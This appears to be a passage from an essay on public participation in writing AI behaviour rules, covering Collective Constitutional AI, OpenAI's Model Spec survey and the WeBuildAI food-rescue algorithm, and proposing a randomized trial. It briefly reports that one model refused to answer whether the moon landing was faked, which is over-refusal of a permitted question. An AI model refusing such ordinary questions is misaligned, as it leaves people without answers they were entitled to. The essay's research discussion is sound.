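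Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which gives everyone the same number of votes to divide among decisions as they like. With ten votes each, the 20 patients could put 200 votes on the drug rule. They would win if the others spent less than about 2% of their 9,800 votes opposing them. Nobody would have to measure anyone's interests, though people could still vote tactically.

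### Consultation without power

Being consulted may give people little influence. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism when nothing guaranteed that officials would act on what they heard. An AI company could likewise survey thousands of people and publish the results without changing its plans.

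*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes current practice as varied and unaccountable, with no shared principles. Two companies can both claim to have involved the public even if one let people write a rule and the other only collected comments.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes participation that only informs an algorithm's designers from participation that goes directly into the algorithm. It recommends the first to organizations that want to keep full control, and the second where people's trust is critical. The difference affects participants' personal stake as well as fairness, because people whose answers can't change a rule gain nothing by thinking hard about it.

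### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to write a constitution for a chatbot. The two organizations recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. Some participants probably used chatbots, but none had to use the one they were helping to train.

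The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with each other's statements. Each had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They deleted "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything.

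The software then sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement accepted by 95% of one group and 50% of the other scores only 0.475, so it misses the cutoff even if most people overall agree with it.

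This scoring method protects a large group with its own outlook, but not a small minority spread across both groups. Suppose 2% of each group take blood thinners, and all of them reject the statement that an AI should always tell people to ask a doctor, while everyone else accepts it. The statement would still score 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, which equals the highest score any statement received. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which seems accurate as far as small groups are concerned.

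A single vote could decide whether a statement became part of the constitution, though nobody could know in advance which votes would be decisive. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 140 votes each. If 90% of one group accepted a statement, along with 40 of the 50 people in the other group who voted on it, its score would be 0.72 and it would just fail. If one more of the 50 accepted it, the score would be about 0.74 and the statement would be included.

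Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The models were equally good at general knowledge and mathematics. On a test that uses incomplete stories to see whether a model fills the gaps with stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

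Paid raters compared the two models 500 times and found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' scores on harm differed by 22 points, which means one would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer.

This is good evidence that changing a constitution changes the model, but not that people write better rules when they have to live with the model, because the two constitutions differed in much more than their writers' stakes. The public's version contained only statements that both groups widely accepted, which alone may have favored impartial-sounding principles. Anthropic's version borrowed from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's employees may even have had the larger stake, since they probably used the company's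 models at work and may have owned company shares.

Participants also voted on each statement separately, so they never had to decide what the AI should do when two principles conflict. A patient might support both "be as helpful as possible" and "avoid harm" without saying which matters more when she asks about ibuprofen. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

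### A survey on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company published *Collective alignment*, a report on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they varied in how much they used AI, so the result would affect heavy users of ChatGPT every day while others would hardly notice it.

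Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained her choices, but didn't write rules or comment on the Spec. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, a random ranking would have scored 50%. The company warns that the model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the Spec.

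People disagreed with the Spec mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI used a language model to find patterns in the rankings and suggest changes that would bring the Spec closer to them. Separately, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated method missed this.

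OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The reviewers considered dangers such as mass political persuasion, which someone ranking four answers to a single prompt had little reason to think about. They were less likely to adopt proposals that affected the highest-priority rules. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

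This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the participants could neither insist on a change nor block one. Still, OpenAI says it changed the Spec in response, and it released the data so that outsiders could check its interpretation. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in such methods.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made larger changes to the Spec and regrouped its guidance under five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the changes without mentioning the survey. It reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the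 models within them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the priority order of instructions was fundamentally unchanged. He regrets the removal of sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI had treated as guidance on style. OpenAI could also remove a change that the public asked for. A public record linking each rule to the input behind it would at least let participants check whether their changes were still in the spec.

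The revised Spec still tells the model to approach questions objectively by default. Participants in the 2025 survey strongly agreed with the Spec on objectivity, and the public's constitution for Anthropic also emphasized it. But the Spec already contained the principle before the survey, so its presence in the revised version doesn't show that the public had any influence.

### A rule for sharing out food

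The participants in WeBuildAI had a more immediate stake. Lee and colleagues spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers decided where each donation went. They often chose the most convenient option, and a fifth of the organizations received 70% of the donations.

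The researchers wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients for donated food, and invited people it would affect to design it. They began with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting one couple as one) and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session. The people who would eat the food took no part, and the researchers relied on staff at the pantries and shelters to speak for them.

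Each participant first chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since they last received a donation. Software inferred from these choices how much weight the participant gave each factor. Most participants then wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished, ten thought the rules inferred from their choices represented their beliefs better than the rules they had written.

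The way people were asked for their preferences affected their answers. One of the employees who allocated donations concentrated on travel time when she compared recipients, but favored poorer neighborhoods when she wrote rules. She kept the version based on her comparisons because she thought travel time mattered more in practice. Similarly, people may give AI developers more idealistic answers when asked to write a constitution than when asked to compare replies.

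For every donation, the algorithm predicted how each participant would rank the possible recipients, gave more points to those higher on each list, and added up the points. Nearly all participants thought that some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the employees, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They favored the employees for their knowledge and responsibility, so they didn't follow the all-affected principle very closely. Because there were only three employees, each had about five times the influence of a participant from a recipient organization.

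Some volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight as short trips, even though volunteers do the driving. The employees put more emphasis on travel time than these volunteers did. They had expected volunteers to care most about short trips, and one did. People who deliver food without pay may be unusually generous, so paid labelers might behave differently.

Lee and colleagues think participants could hardly manipulate the algorithm, because each person's model would affect many donations that nobody could predict. That seems too optimistic. A pantry manager can't predict individual donations, but she knows whether her pantry is large or small, and she can expect more food over the year if she gives extra weight to organizations of that size.

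One volunteer had a different worry. She had worked hard on her own model and couldn't tell whether the others had taken as much care.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
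| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are clear improvements, but participation may not have caused them. Choosing recipients at random reduced inequality even further, to 32, so an algorithm can spread donations more evenly than busy dispatchers did without using anybody's values. Random choice wouldn't have favored poorer areas, but outsiders who knew that poverty mattered could have written a rule that did. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with one that outsiders had designed.

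Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the organization more, although one volunteer trusted the organization less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food. Participation could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the rules, provided it makes people more willing to keep donating and driving.

The researchers hadn't yet put the algorithm into use, so nobody had experienced its effects. Dispatchers would also have made the final choice from its top 12 recommendations. A later tool called Suggested Nonprofits grew out of work with Lee and another researcher, according to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*. It removes recipients that are closed or can't take the donation, then ranks the rest by distance and by how recently they received food. Dispatchers still decide, and Food Rescue Hero doesn't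 mention any voting by volunteers or recipients. The tool also leaves out local figures on food insecurity because they are missing for some areas, even though favoring places with poor access to food was one of the few things everyone in WeBuildAI had agreed on.

### Why the pilots can't isolate a stake

| Pilot | Did participants have to live with the result? | What power did they have? | What did the researchers compare? |
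|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | No, though some may have used similar chatbots | Their votes selected the principles, after researchers removed some statements and before they reworded others | Models trained on the public's and Anthropic's constitutions |
| OpenAI's survey | Only those who used its models | OpenAI decided which changes to make | Participants' rankings and a model's reading of the Spec |
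| WeBuildAI | They would have, if the organization had adopted it | Their models voted on each recommendation, but a dispatcher had the final say | The algorithm, past human decisions and random choice |

None of these pilots compared people who had to live under the rules they wrote with similar people who didn't. The WeBuildAI participants had the clearest stake, but they also had the most relevant experience, the most time to think and the most influence. If their rule was better than one outsiders would have written, any of those other advantages could explain why.

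Comparing heavy and light users in OpenAI's survey wouldn't isolate the effect of having a personal stake. Heavy users have more at stake, but they also know more about what chatbots can do, and they may be heavy users because they already like how chatbots behave.

### The missing trial

A trial could isolate the effect of a personal stake by assigning it at random. Suppose researchers recruit renters and small landlords and put them in groups of three. Each group writes a constitution for an assistant that gives advice on rental disputes, and ten people then use that assistant for six months. In half of the groups, the three drafters are among the ten users. In the other half, all ten users are strangers, and the drafters use an assistant that follows another group's constitution.

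The researchers tell each group which arrangement applies before it starts writing. All drafters get the same pay, instructions, time and influence over their constitution. They all know that it will affect real people, and they will all use some assistant themselves. The groups differ only in whether that assistant will follow the rules they wrote.

For the stake to be real, participants would need to agree to use only their assigned assistant for rental questions. Some would probably switch to another one anyway. The researchers should still count them in their original groups, because those who switch may have had the worst assistants.

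The researchers could measure how carefully each group works by giving it a starting draft with ten planted faults, such as two rules that contradict each other, and counting how many it corrects. To measure the quality of the resulting assistants, they could put the same questions to each one and have housing lawyers grade the answers without knowing which kind of group wrote the rules. Six months later, they could ask both sides how the users' disputes turned out. They should leave out the drafters' own ratings, since people may rate an assistant more generously if they wrote its rules.

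Such a trial needs many groups, because each group writes one constitution and so counts as a single result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 63 groups of each kind, or 378 drafters. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 groups of each kind, or 1,050 drafters, which is about as many people as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited to write one constitution.

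Training 350 models would be expensive. The researchers could instead give each constitution to the same model as written instructions. A model might follow instructions differently from principles it had learned in training, so they could also train models on a few of the constitutions and compare the results.

If drafters who had to use their own assistant corrected more of the planted faults, the stake would have made them more careful. If their assistants served people like them better but gave the other side worse advice, the stake would have made them more biased. Both could happen at once, so the researchers should report results for landlords and tenants separately. They could also add groups that draw lots for the role of landlord or tenant after writing the rules, to test whether a veil of ignorance removes the bias but keeps the extra care.

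Food charities might be a cheaper place to start. *AI-based Volunteer Engagement for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms* describes a randomized trial in Food Rescue Hero's network, so an experiment there is feasible. Volunteers could be randomly assigned to write the delivery rules for either their own city or another one.

If having to live with the rules made no difference even to drafters in groups of three, it would be very unlikely to matter to one labeler among thousands. If it did make a difference, researchers would still have to repeat the trial with larger groups to find out how quickly the effect fades with group size.
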